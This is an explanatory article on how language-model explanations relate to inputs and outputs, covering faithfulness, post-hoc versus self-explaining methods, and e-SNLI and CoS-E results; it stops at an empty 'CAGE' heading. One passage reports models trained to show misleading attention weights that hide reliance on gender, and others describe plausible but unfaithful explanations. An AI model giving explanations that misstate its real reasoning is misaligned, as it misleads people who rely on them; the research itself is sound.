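# Types of explanation for language models: how input, output and explanation relate

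## What are the input, the output and the explanation of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. People use such models to classify documents, answer questions and check claims, and they often want reasons along with the answer. The input (*x*) is the text the model receives, the output (*y*) is the answer or label it returns, and the explanation (*e*) is the set of reasons that come with the answer. Some papers write I, O and R (for "rationale") for these. Researchers sort explanations by how *e* relates to *x* and *y*, including whether the explanation comes before or after the answer, whether the answer depends on it, and whether the same model produces both.

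In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of textual explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) treat an explanation as an answer to why a given input has a given label. The literature calls this kind of explanation local because it concerns a single prediction. An explanation of a whole model describes how the model behaves across all its inputs, such as which words tend to make a film-review classifier predict "negative".

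### Two examples

CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Here *x* is the question with its choices, and the correct *y* is "have fun".

The other example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging how two sentences relate. A system reads a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a hypothesis. It labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the two conflict, and *neutral* otherwise. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives simple cases. A man who leans over a pickup truck is touching a truck, so the label is entailment. An adult who holds a stick cannot be walking away empty-handed, so the label is contradiction.

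In the neutral example, the premise describes a child laughing in a yellow plastic swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The woman might be the mother, but she might also be an aunt or a babysitter, so the premise doesn't establish whether the hypothesis is true.

| | Hamburger question | Swing pair |
|---|---|---|
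| Input (*x*) | The question and its three choices | The premise and the hypothesis |
| Output (*y*) | Have fun | Neutral |
| A possible highlight (*e*) | "hamburger with friends" | "mother", "daughter" |
| The annotator's free-text explanation (*e*) | "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." | "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." |

A highlight is an explanation made of words selected from the input. Older papers call it an extractive rationale. It should be short, and it should be sufficient, meaning that the selected words are enough to predict *y* without the rest of *x*. Some researchers also want highlights to be comprehensive, meaning that the unselected words contain no evidence for *y*. If a film review contains the word "great" twice, marking one occurrence can give a sufficient highlight, but not a comprehensive one. A free-text explanation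 is written in ordinary sentences and may include information that is not in *x*.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) present both examples side by side in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* to argue that highlights fall short on tasks that need reasoning. The words "hamburger with friends" show where in the question to look but do not contain the link to the answer, which is that a meal with friends is a social occasion and that people go to social occasions to enjoy themselves. The written sentence supplies at least part of that link.

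The gap is wider in the swing pair. "Mother" and "daughter" go beyond the premise, but the label depends on how they relate to "woman" and "child", and a list of words cannot express a relation. Camburu and colleagues give another example, in which a system picks out "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader can't tell from the list whether the system has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or even whether it has paired the right words.

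Wiegreffe and Marasović go further and argue that no highlight can truly justify a neutral label. They compare it to the label "no personal attack" in a dataset of online comments. A comment gets that label because it contains nothing offensive, so an annotator has nothing to highlight. This limit depends on the task, however. When a review calls a film horrendous, a highlight leaves out very little of the reason for its label.

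Both forms are still in use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) studies them together with chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### How people wrote the standard explanations

People wrote the two free-text explanations in the table, and how the researchers collected them affects what we can learn from them about models.

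The e-SNLI dataset adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 labeled sentence pairs. Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation. The explanation had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words with the same spelling. It also had to contain other words, because the researchers wanted an explicit link between the keywords.

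The rules differed by label. For an entailment, workers had to highlight something in the premise and justify every part of the hypothesis that was not already in the premise. For a contradiction, they had to highlight something in both sentences, and for a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. One good reason was enough for either of these two labels. In the swing example, which is neutral, workers therefore could not highlight "child" or "woman", because both words are in the premise, even though the written reason depends on them.

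Camburu and colleagues also asked for self-contained explanations. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", which makes sense only next to the sentences it is about. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against treating this as a general standard. It was a decision about one dataset, and an explanation can be valid even if readers need the input to understand it.

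The dataset has one explanation for each of 549,367 training pairs and three for each of the 9,842 validation pairs and 9,824 test pairs. To check quality, Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit when a worker had included only some of the necessary reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment pairs, 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. Workers often justified only one part of an entailed hypothesis. In other cases the hypothesis nearly repeated the premise, so workers had little to explain and restated it.

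Some workers also wrote empty formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", copying in both sentences whole, which fits any neutral pair. The researchers listed such templates, searched the dataset for close matches and had people rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched. Milder templates remained, and Wiegreffe and Marasović cite later work that found 28 common patterns, each tied to one label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailments. They do not count every such pattern as a defect, because people may naturally explain this task in a few fixed ways.

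CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) does the same for CommonsenseQA. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built the questions in *CommonsenseQA* from ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts and the relations between them. They took one concept and several others that had the same relation to it, then asked crowd workers to write questions that mention the first concept and have only one of the others as the answer. Because the wrong answers are also related to the first concept, word association alone should not be enough to find the right one. This procedure produced 12,247 questions.

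Salesforce's *Commonsense Explanations (CoS-E) Dataset* has both a highlight and a free-text explanation for these questions. Workers again knew the correct answer, highlighted the words in the question that supported it, and then wrote a sentence explaining it. The controls were looser, and workers were not asked for self-contained reasons. Automatic checks required at least one highlighted word and at least four words of explanation, and rejected text that just copied the question or the choices. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training questions and 950 validation questions, each with three choices. Version 1.11 has 9,741 training questions and 1,221 validation questions, each with five choices. Neither version has explanations for the test questions.

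The larger version of CoS-E has serious faults. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" (misspelling included) attached to 529 different questions, probably by one annotator, and "health complications" attached to 134. Another 522 explanations were variants of "this word is the most relevant". The average explanation is about seven tokens (words or pieces of words) long, compared with nearly thirteen in version 1.0. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers judge each of 100 human explanations from each dataset. A majority of raters accepted 78% of those from e-SNLI but only 16% of those from CoS-E. An example of the kind they rejected is "health complications" as the explanation for answering "printer" to a question about what one fills with ink to print.

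Wiegreffe and colleagues report results on version 1.0 because it is cleaner, although 58% of its explanations contain the correct answer. Salesforce warns that the underlying questions use female pronouns disproportionately in negative contexts, a bias that carries over into the explanations.

These faults limit what a score on CoS-E can mean, but even in a flawless dataset of this kind, annotators would be explaining why the correct label is correct. They never saw a model at work, so their explanations don't describe how one reaches an answer. Often they were not explaining their own judgement either, since other people had chosen the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that an annotator who doubts the label can offer only a hypothesis or a guess about it. A model trained on these datasets to write explanations therefore learns to write the kind of explanation a person would give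 to defend a given answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can therefore be good in two ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction.

The swing pair shows that plausibility and faithfulness are different properties. A classifier might ignore the premise and correctly return "neutral" only because the hypothesis contains "mother", a word that appeared mostly in neutral hypotheses during training. The annotator's explanation, that child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother, would then be plausible but entirely unfaithful, because the classifier never compared "woman" with "mother". It would be faithful to explain that the hypothesis contains the word "mother",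 but this would convince nobody as a reason for the label.

Real classifiers take shortcuts of this kind. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a model can reach 67% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, where guessing would give about a third. Some words predict the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "friends" and "old" appear very often in neutral pairs. Explanations are harder to produce by shortcut. When Camburu and colleagues trained networks on the hypothesis alone, the networks got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

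A correct explanation doesn't show that the model reached its label for the right reasons. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large model could learn to label and to explain equally well without using shared information for the two tasks. The label could then still come from the shortcut, while the explanation comes from a proper reading of both sentences.

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an unconvincing one would at least make the judge cautious.

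They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. A rater who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The acceptance rates that Narang and colleagues collected are therefore evidence only about plausibility. Agreement with human-written explanations has the same weakness.

An explanation can also be useful without showing how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words in the input whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking markings and do better at their task, yet the markings would have nothing to do with how the system decides. Sun therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as a third quality, separate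 from the other two.

Measuring faithfulness directly is difficult because there is no agreed account of what a model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, and they leave open whether these are true:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
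- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. A method whose explanations change sharply between near-identical cases is then unfaithful.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The assumption about independent parts lets researchers test highlights by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the answer changes. If "hamburger with friends" led the model to answer "have fun", removing those words should change the answer, and removing the others should not. Free-text explanations are harder to test this way because they do not identify which input words to delete.

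Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever pass such tests completely. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch, and a researcher who looks for one will usually find it. They would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and measure it for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might then be faithful enough to rely on for film reviews but not for question answering.

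## What do "post-hoc" and "self-explaining" mean?

Most surveys of the field sort explanations mainly by whether they are post-hoc or self-explaining. A post-hoc explanation comes from an additional step after the model has made its prediction, while a self-explaining system produces its explanation as part of making the prediction. Some researchers call such systems self-explanatory, built-in or intrinsic, with roughly the same meaning. Yet researchers classify some of the same systems differently, because the distinction combines several questions, and a system can count as post-hoc on one and self-explaining on another.

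### A two-by-two scheme

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) combines this distinction with the one between local explanations and global ones, which concern the whole model. The survey sorts 50 papers from the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds systems to handle human language) into the four resulting categories. At least two reviewers classified each paper.

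| | Post-hoc | Self-explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Additional operations explain a single prediction after the model has made it. Example: LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. 11 papers. | The model itself explains a single prediction, through information it produces while predicting. Example: attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a later stage of the computation. 35 papers. |
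| Global | Additional operations explain how the model predicts in general. Example: a taxonomy that researchers derive from a trained network's representations of words. 3 papers. | The predictive model doubles as the explanation of its own reasoning. Example: a system that learns readable rules for negation. 1 paper. |

Forty-six of the 50 papers were about local explanations. Danilevsky and colleagues were not surprised by this because they had looked for explanations that justify predictions and left out work on how models behave in general.

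The count of 35 papers in the local self-explaining cell is less certain. In 22 of them, the explanation is a set of importance scores for parts of the input. These include papers on attention, which other researchers classify as post-hoc. First-derivative saliency, one way of computing such scores, appears in both local cells. It measures how much the output would change if a part of the input changed slightly. Danilevsky and colleagues also gave each paper a single main category, although some papers present methods of both kinds.

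### Five families of methods

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, review more than 110 methods and group them by how they work. Their example is a model that reads "This movie is great. I love it." and labels it positive. Each family would explain the label differently:

- Similarity-based methods look for training examples that the model represents in a similar way, such as "The movie is awesome".
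- Analysis of model-internal structures examines parts of the network. It might show that "great" and "love" have the highest attention weights.
- Backpropagation-based methods work backwards from the output to compute how sensitive it is to a small change in each word. First-derivative saliency belongs here.
- Counterfactual intervention changes something and observes the effect. Replacing "great" with "OK" might make the model much less confident that the review is positive.
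- Self-explanatory models give an explanation as a by-product of predicting, for example a sentence pointing out that "great" and "love" show a positive feeling about the film.

Lyu and colleagues then compare the families by several properties, including time and access. For time, they class self-explanatory models as built-in and the other four families as post-hoc. For access, they distinguish black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, from white-box methods, which can also use its internals. Counterfactual intervention is the only family that includes black-box methods.

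Similarity-based and backpropagation-based methods are local, while the other families include both local and global methods. All five families include methods that produce importance scores, but only self-explanatory models give explanations in ordinary language or as causal graphs, which are diagrams of cause and effect.

Listing the properties separately helps clarify terms that mix them. Some older taxonomies treat "example-based", "local" and "global" as three rival classes, although the first term describes what an explanation consists of and the other two describe how much it covers. The term "saliency method" is also unclear because it specifies that the explanation consists of importance scores for the input, but not how those scores are computed.

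### Three tests in one distinction

"Post-hoc" has a similar problem, as its definitions show. Danilevsky and colleagues ask when the explanation arises, but also whether the model itself supplies it. Lyu and colleagues likewise define post-hoc explanation as an external method explaining a prediction that already exists. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) call an explanation intrinsic if the system generates it during the prediction and the model also relies on it.

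Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, classify methods by reliance alone, a criterion they call causal necessity. They count a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path that leads to the output, so that modifying them alters the output directly.

These definitions contain three separate tests:

- When does the explanation arise, relative to the prediction?
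- Does the same model produce both?
- Does the answer depend on the explanation?

Four kinds of system show how the tests can come apart.

LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. To explain why the model classified a film review as positive, it makes many randomly altered copies of the review, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simple model's weights serve as importance scores for the words, but they describe the original model only for inputs similar to this review.

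In a select-then-predict system, one part picks words from the input, and the other predicts the label from those words alone. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes the version that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built in 2016. The training favours short selections, so the selected words form a highlight. The system learns from the correct labels only, without being shown which words to pick.

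A separate text generator is a language model trained on human-written explanations. It receives the input and another model's answer, then writes a sentence supporting that answer.

| | When does the explanation arise? | Does the same model produce it? | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | During the prediction | Yes | Disputed |
| LIME-style feature scores | After the prediction | No, a simpler substitute model does | No |
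| Highlight from a select-then-predict system | Before the prediction | Yes, if both parts count as one model | Yes, the predictor sees nothing else |
| Sentence from a separate text generator | After the prediction | No | No |

Every test classifies LIME and the separate generator as post-hoc and the select-then-predict system as self-explaining. But the predictor's dependence on the selected words shows only which words it used, not how it used them. Lyu and colleagues point out that the predictor might respond to something as superficial as the number of words it receives.

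Attention is the difficult case. Inside the network, each word has a vector, which is a list of numbers. For every position *j*, the attention mechanism computes a new vector

*z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*v*ᵢ)

where *v*ᵢ is the current vector for word *i*, *f* is a transformation that the network has learned, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The new vector is thus a weighted average over all the words. The weights are part of the computation, and researchers can read them off without a second model, so attention passes the tests of timing and of origin. Whether the answer depends on the weights is less clear.

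Lyu and colleagues recount a long debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace studied a model that labeled a film review negative and gave the most weight to "waste" and "asking". When they substituted weights that favored "myself" and "was", the prediction barely changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a model would probably not learn such weights by itself. Pruthi and colleagues then trained models to produce misleading weights. One model that guessed people's occupations gave very little weight to "he" and "she" but still relied on gender.

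Other researchers found a stronger connection in machine translation, where changing the attention weights that link the original sentence to the translation substantially alters the result. How much the answer depends on attention therefore seems to vary with the task and the part of the network. Even strong dependence would not make a weight a good importance score. After the first stage, each word's vector already contains information from other words, so a high weight at one position may have little to do with the word there.

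### Where the surveys disagree

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use "post-hoc" for methods that explain a model after it is trained, and "intrinsic" for methods that depend on a model whose design makes it interpretable. Camburu's thesis makes almost the same distinction between post-hoc methods, which explain a model that is already trained and fixed, and self-explanatory models, which contain a module that generates explanations and usually influences the training of the rest of the model.

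The "post" in "post-hoc" can therefore mean after the prediction or after the training. Both meanings usually apply, as they do to LIME. But when a model is trained to give an answer and then its reasons, the reasons are post-hoc only in the first sense.

The table compares how five surveys classify attention and CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations). Rajani and colleagues built CAGE by training an early GPT language model on the human explanations in CoS-E.

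| | What makes a method self-explaining or intrinsic | Attention | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | The explanation comes from information the model emits while predicting | Self-explaining | Self-explaining |
| Camburu | The model contains a module that generates explanations | Self-explaining | Self-explaining |
| Madsen and colleagues | The method depends on a model that is interpretable by design | Intrinsic | Post-hoc |
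| Lyu and colleagues | The model produces the explanation at the same time as the prediction | Post-hoc | Self-explaining |
| Calderon and Reichart | The explanation arises during the prediction and the model relies on it | Post-hoc | Intrinsic |

The disagreement about attention is partly about what counts as the explanation. The network produces the attention weights while it predicts, which is a reason to call attention "self-explaining". But a person inspects the weights afterwards and concludes that a heavily weighted word mattered, so Lyu and colleagues treat attention as something to analyze. Calderon and Reichart group attention with LIME and other methods that score the input.

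The surveys describe two different versions of CAGE. Madsen and colleagues discuss one in which the generator already has the answer. Lyu and colleagues discuss one in which the generator writes an explanation first, and a second model then answers from the question and the explanation together. Each survey's classification is reasonable for the version it discusses. But Lyu and colleagues note that even in the explanation-first version, the answering model could ignore the explanation and use only the question. The method would then fail Calderon and Reichart's reliance condition for intrinsic methods.

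Calderon and Reichart count a text as a natural language explanation only if a system gives it for *its own* prediction, which excludes generators that explain another model. They therefore conclude that all natural language explanations are intrinsic. Yet they include systems that answer first and explain afterwards. Such an explanation comes from the system that gave the answer, but the answer cannot depend on a text that did not exist yet. They do allow that individual methods may be exceptions to the general pattern of a class.

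Lyu and colleagues are more open about the same case. They classify answer-first systems as self-explanatory models, but compare them to post-hoc methods and warn that they share a weakness. The predictor does not depend on the explainer, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the reasoning behind the prediction.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "natural language explanation" in almost the opposite way. It divides methods first by whether people adapt the model to a task through further training or through prompts, and then into local and global. For local methods in the further-training group, it says that a separate model typically generates the natural language explanations, and it contrasts these with the chain of thought that a large language model writes itself. A finding about "natural language explanations" may therefore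 concern the output of a separate model in one survey and a system's account of its own answer in another.

This affects far more work than it did in 2020. Calderon and Reichart had a language model sort about 2,000 papers on interpretability by type of method. Among NLP papers from 2023 and 2024, natural language explanations were the method in 30.8% of those that used large language models and 10.9% of the rest. In other fields, the shares were 48.7% and 6.2%.

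Gao and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by testing only whether the model's output depends on the explanation. LIME is clearly post-hoc by this test, because changing its scores has no effect on the model. Gao and colleagues do not classify attention weights or text generators, but an explanation that a system adds after its answer would fail their test, whichever model wrote it.

An answer can also depend only partly on its explanation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as shape or colour, and then computes its answer from them. In hybrid versions, other information reaches the answer through a side channel, so the concepts no longer fully determine it. Gao and colleagues still call these models intrinsic, and accept that the explanation matches the computation less closely in return for better performance.

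The surveys also differ over the word "rationalization". Madsen and colleagues apply it to written explanations that come after a prediction, but call it a misnomer because a rationalization, as dictionaries define it, can be false. This objection is a little odd, since they also report that critics often accuse post-hoc methods of giving false explanations. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) use the word interchangeably with "explanation" and "justification". They apply it to text that a model writes or selects from the input, in both post-hoc and self-explaining methods, so their use of the word doesn't imply that the reasons came after the prediction.

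### What each side gains

Post-hoc methods are attractive mainly because they leave the model unchanged. Madsen and colleagues point out that these methods cannot reduce the model's performance and that they work on models already in use. If a system causes harm and the case goes to court, someone may have to explain a model that was not designed for it. Banks likewise assess the quality of their models after building them. Methods that need only inputs and outputs can explain a model whose internals are secret, although Camburu warns that they may pick up correlations that do not reflect how the model works.

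A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Danilevsky and colleagues note that the simple model in a method like LIME may reach its predictions by a completely different mechanism from the original. Methods that change the input directly have other problems. Lyu and colleagues give the example "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." The review stays negative if either "mediocre" or "bad" is removed, because the other word remains, so a method that tests one word at a time could score both as unimportant. Deletions can also leave text that makes no sense, and the model's output on such text may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences.

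Self-explaining systems avoid the extra step, but they require building or training the model differently, which can make it better or worse at its task. Camburu cites Lei and colleagues, whose selection step did not hurt performance on sentiment analysis, and Rajani and colleagues, who got better results on commonsense questions by training with human explanations. Lyu and colleagues cite several studies that did find a trade-off, and conclude that the effect depends on the task, the model and how the system uses the explanations. If an explanation module makes a model worse, Camburu suggests keeping the plain model and adding a post-hoc method.

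A self-explaining design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Madsen and colleagues repeat Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that the claim "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Neural module networks, for example, break a question into steps that a person can read. To find out whether a picture shows more donuts than bagels, the system might count the donuts, count the bagels and compare the two numbers, with a separate module for each operation. But developers usually train the whole chain only on final answers, so the modules may not do what their names suggest. The comparing module could produce the answer without using the counts. Lyu and colleagues report that Subramanian and colleagues found failures of this kind, and that the remedies made the system more faithful but less accurate.

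For a long time, models that were transparent by design were too simple for most language tasks. Gao and colleagues argue that this is changing, and describe newer designs that perform competitively with ordinary models. But most of the tests have been on small or medium-sized models, and the added constraints can make training slower and less stable.

Researchers can also apply post-hoc methods to a self-explaining system, and Madsen and colleagues suggest that agreement between the two kinds of explanation can help validate both. Gao and colleagues recommend post-hoc tools for stress-testing models that are meant to be interpretable by design. In a neural module network, for example, a researcher could alter the output of the counting modules and see whether the final answer changes.

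## In what order can a system produce its answer and its explanation?

A system that gives both an answer and an explanation has to produce them in some order, and researchers write the possible orders as products of conditional probabilities. The expression *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of an answer *y* given the input *x*, and *p*(*e*|*x*,*y*) is the probability of an explanation *e* given the input and the answer. A model receives the text to the right of the bar before it produces the text to the left. The hamburger question, with its choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", can serve as the input in every case.

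### Answer first

In a predict-then-explain system, one model picks the answer and another then writes the explanation:

*p*(*y*|*x*) · *p*(*e*|*x*,*y*)

question → answer; question + answer → explanation

The predictor receives the hamburger question with its choices and returns "have fun". The explainer receives the same text plus "have fun", and might write, as the human annotator did, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. If the predictor had returned "indigestion", the explainer would have had to support that answer instead, perhaps by writing that greasy food upsets the stomach.

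Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, give real examples in which an explainer generates a justification for whichever label it receives. They took sentence pairs that their predictor had labeled wrongly and ran the explainer once with the predicted label and once with the correct one. In one pair, a person in a purple shirt paints an image of a woman on a wall, and the hypothesis is that a woman paints a portrait of a person. The explainer wrote "A portrait is an image" for the predicted label, entailment, and "Not all images are a portrait" for the correct label, neutral.

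A single model can also produce both texts. The formula for this joint, or self-rationalizing, arrangement is

*p*(*y*,*e*|*x*)

question → answer + explanation

The usual example is Narang and colleagues' version of T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained the model to write the label, then the word "explanation", then the reasons. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5 in the same way on the commonsense questions. For the hamburger question, their model wrote "have fun" and then "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do."

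The joint formula doesn't specify an order, but the model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the input and the tokens before it. Because the label comes first, the joint probability equals *p*(*y*|*x*) · *p*(*e*|*x*,*y*), the same product as for two separate models. Here, one set of parameters produces both the label and the explanation, so a system built on T5's base version needs about 220 million parameters instead of 440 million.

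Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, also tested a shared model that produces each text from the input alone:

*p*(*y*|*x*) · *p*(*e*|*x*)

question → answer; question → explanation

A word at the start of the input tells the model whether to answer or to explain. The model could answer the hamburger question with "tasty" and, in a separate run, explain that people meet their friends to have a good time. The same parameters produce both texts, but nothing else in this arrangement makes them match.

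### Explanation first

An explain-then-predict system reverses the order. In the strict version, the model that answers receives the explanation but not the input:

*p*(*e*|*x*) · *p*(*y*|*e*)

question → explanation → answer

In the looser version, it receives both:

*p*(*e*|*x*) · *p*(*y*|*x*,*e*)

question → explanation; question + explanation → answer

Suppose the first model writes the annotator's sentence about a hamburger with friends and a good time. In the strict version, the second model must choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from that sentence alone. It will probably choose correctly, because "have fun" is close in meaning to "a good time". But it can't know that the question was about what people are trying to do, and "tasty" also fits a hamburger. Wiegreffe and colleagues object that hiding the question turns the task into a different one. In the looser version,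 the second model can also use the question.

The strict version assumes that the explanation contains everything in the input that matters for the answer. Camburu and colleagues describe a case where this fails. If the premise is that a woman is in the park, "a woman is a person" correctly explains both why the premise entails that a person is in the park and why it contradicts the claim that no person is in the park. A classifier that receives only this explanation has to give the same label in both cases, so it will get at least one wrong. An annotator could avoid the problem by mentioning the negation in the explanation, but the dataset's rules don't require it.

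In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier on human-written explanations with and without the question. It answered 84.5% of three-choice questions correctly when given only the explanation and the choices, and 89.8% when also given the question. The annotators knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so the researchers treat both figures as upper bounds.

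The name "explain-then-predict" covers both versions, which causes some confusion. Sun gives only the looser formula, and uses it for chain of thought too, but cites as an example Camburu and colleagues' system, whose classifier never received the input.

### One explanation for each candidate answer

A system can also write an explanation for every possible answer and then choose among them. With three candidates, the formula is

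*p*(*e*₁|*x*,*y*₁) · *p*(*e*₂|*x*,*y*₂) · *p*(*e*₃|*x*,*y*₃) · *p*(*y*|*x*,*e*₁,*e*₂,*e*₃)

question + each candidate → one explanation per candidate; question + all explanations → answer

For the hamburger question, the generator might write that friends meet to enjoy themselves, that hamburgers taste good, and that greasy food upsets the stomach. A second model compares the three explanations and picks an answer. The system then returns that answer with its explanation.

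Hase and colleagues do the comparison as follows. For each candidate *aᵢ*, they build a text *sᵢ* that contains the question and the explanation for that candidate. T5 then computes *p*(*aᵢ*|*sᵢ*), the probability of writing that candidate after reading that text. These probabilities come from different texts, so they don't have to add up to 1, and the researchers divide each by their sum:

*p*(*aᵢ*) = *p*(*aᵢ*|*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ *p*(*aⱼ*|*sⱼ*)

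If the three raw values were 0.45 for "have fun", 0.30 for "tasty" and 0.15 for "indigestion", they would sum to 0.90, and the final probabilities would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) applies the same idea to natural language inference, with a separate generator for each of the three labels. Jang and Lukasiewicz point out that separate generators would not work for CommonsenseQA, where every question has its own answer choices. Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by giving one generator the candidate answer as part of its input. In both systems, each explanation depends on a candidate answer, but the final answer can still depend on the explanations.

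### The e-SNLI models

Camburu and colleagues built one system in each order for the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. Their answer-first system, PredictAndExplain, extends an existing classifier called InferSent. A recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, turns the premise into a vector *u* and the hypothesis into a vector *v*. The system then combines them:

*f* = [*u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|, *u* ⊙ *v*]

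The vector *f* places the two vectors side by side with their element-by-element absolute differences and products. A classifier computes the label from *f*. A second recurrent network, the decoder, writes the explanation from *f*, with the label as its first word. The researchers gave the decoder the correct label during training and the classifier's label during testing.

They trained the classifier and the decoder together on a weighted sum of their errors:

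*L* = α *L*(label) + (1 − α) *L*(explanation)

The explanation error is summed over every word, so it is much larger than the label error. The weight α is meant to offset this difference. The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, along with several decoder sizes, and kept the combination with the best label accuracy on the validation pairs, which had α = 0.6.

For the explanation-first system, ExplainThenPredict, the researchers removed the classifier and set α to 0, so that the network learned only to write explanations. They also stopped giving it the label. A separate network learned to identify the label from an explanation alone, as in the strict formula. The researchers built one version without attention and one whose decoder could attend to individual words of the premise and the hypothesis. They chose the final models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts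 the words that people wrote.

| | Label accuracy | Correct explanations | Explanations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, no explanations | 84.01% | – | – |
| PredictAndExplain | 83.96% | 34.68% | The 80 of 100 with a correct label |
| ExplainThenPredict, no attention | 81.59% | 49.8% | All 100 |
| ExplainThenPredict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | All 100 |

The accuracy figures are averages over five training runs on the full test set. Adding explanations after the answer left accuracy essentially unchanged, while deriving the answer from the explanation lowered it by a little over two points. Most of that loss must come from the generator, because the network that predicts answers from explanations reached 96.83% accuracy on human-written ones.

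The explanation scores are harder to interpret. The researchers first tried BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a text shares with reference texts. PredictAndExplain scored 22.40, but human explanations compared with each other scored only 22.51. The researchers concluded that BLEU was not useful here and graded the first 100 test items by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete reasons.

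In one of those items, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera. The hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture, and the correct label is entailment. PredictAndExplain predicted neutral and wrote that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean the men are posing. That explanation is a reasonable defence of the wrong label, and it scored 0. ExplainThenPredict without attention predicted the correct label but wrote only that young men are people, which is one of the three reasons needed, and scored 0.33.

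Explanations score higher in the table when they come first, but the two systems differ in more than their order. The researchers selected PredictAndExplain for its labels and ExplainThenPredict for its explanations, and they trained the first on both tasks and the second only on explanations. They acknowledge that this is part of the reason for PredictAndExplain's low score. Attention, which is unrelated to order, accounts for another 14 points, so the version without attention is the fairer comparison. That leaves a gap of about 15 points, and the samples are so small that each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

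But the different denominators make the gap look smaller than it is. PredictAndExplain's 34.68% leaves out the 20 items it labeled wrongly, on the grounds that an explanation of a wrong label cannot be correct. Counting those items as failures would lower its score to about 28%.

Camburu and colleagues argue that ExplainThenPredict gives more reason to trust that a correct label is based on the right reasons. Their results cast some doubt on this. The version without attention got about 82% of the labels right but only about half of the explanations, so many correct labels must have come from faulty or incomplete explanations.

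### CAGE

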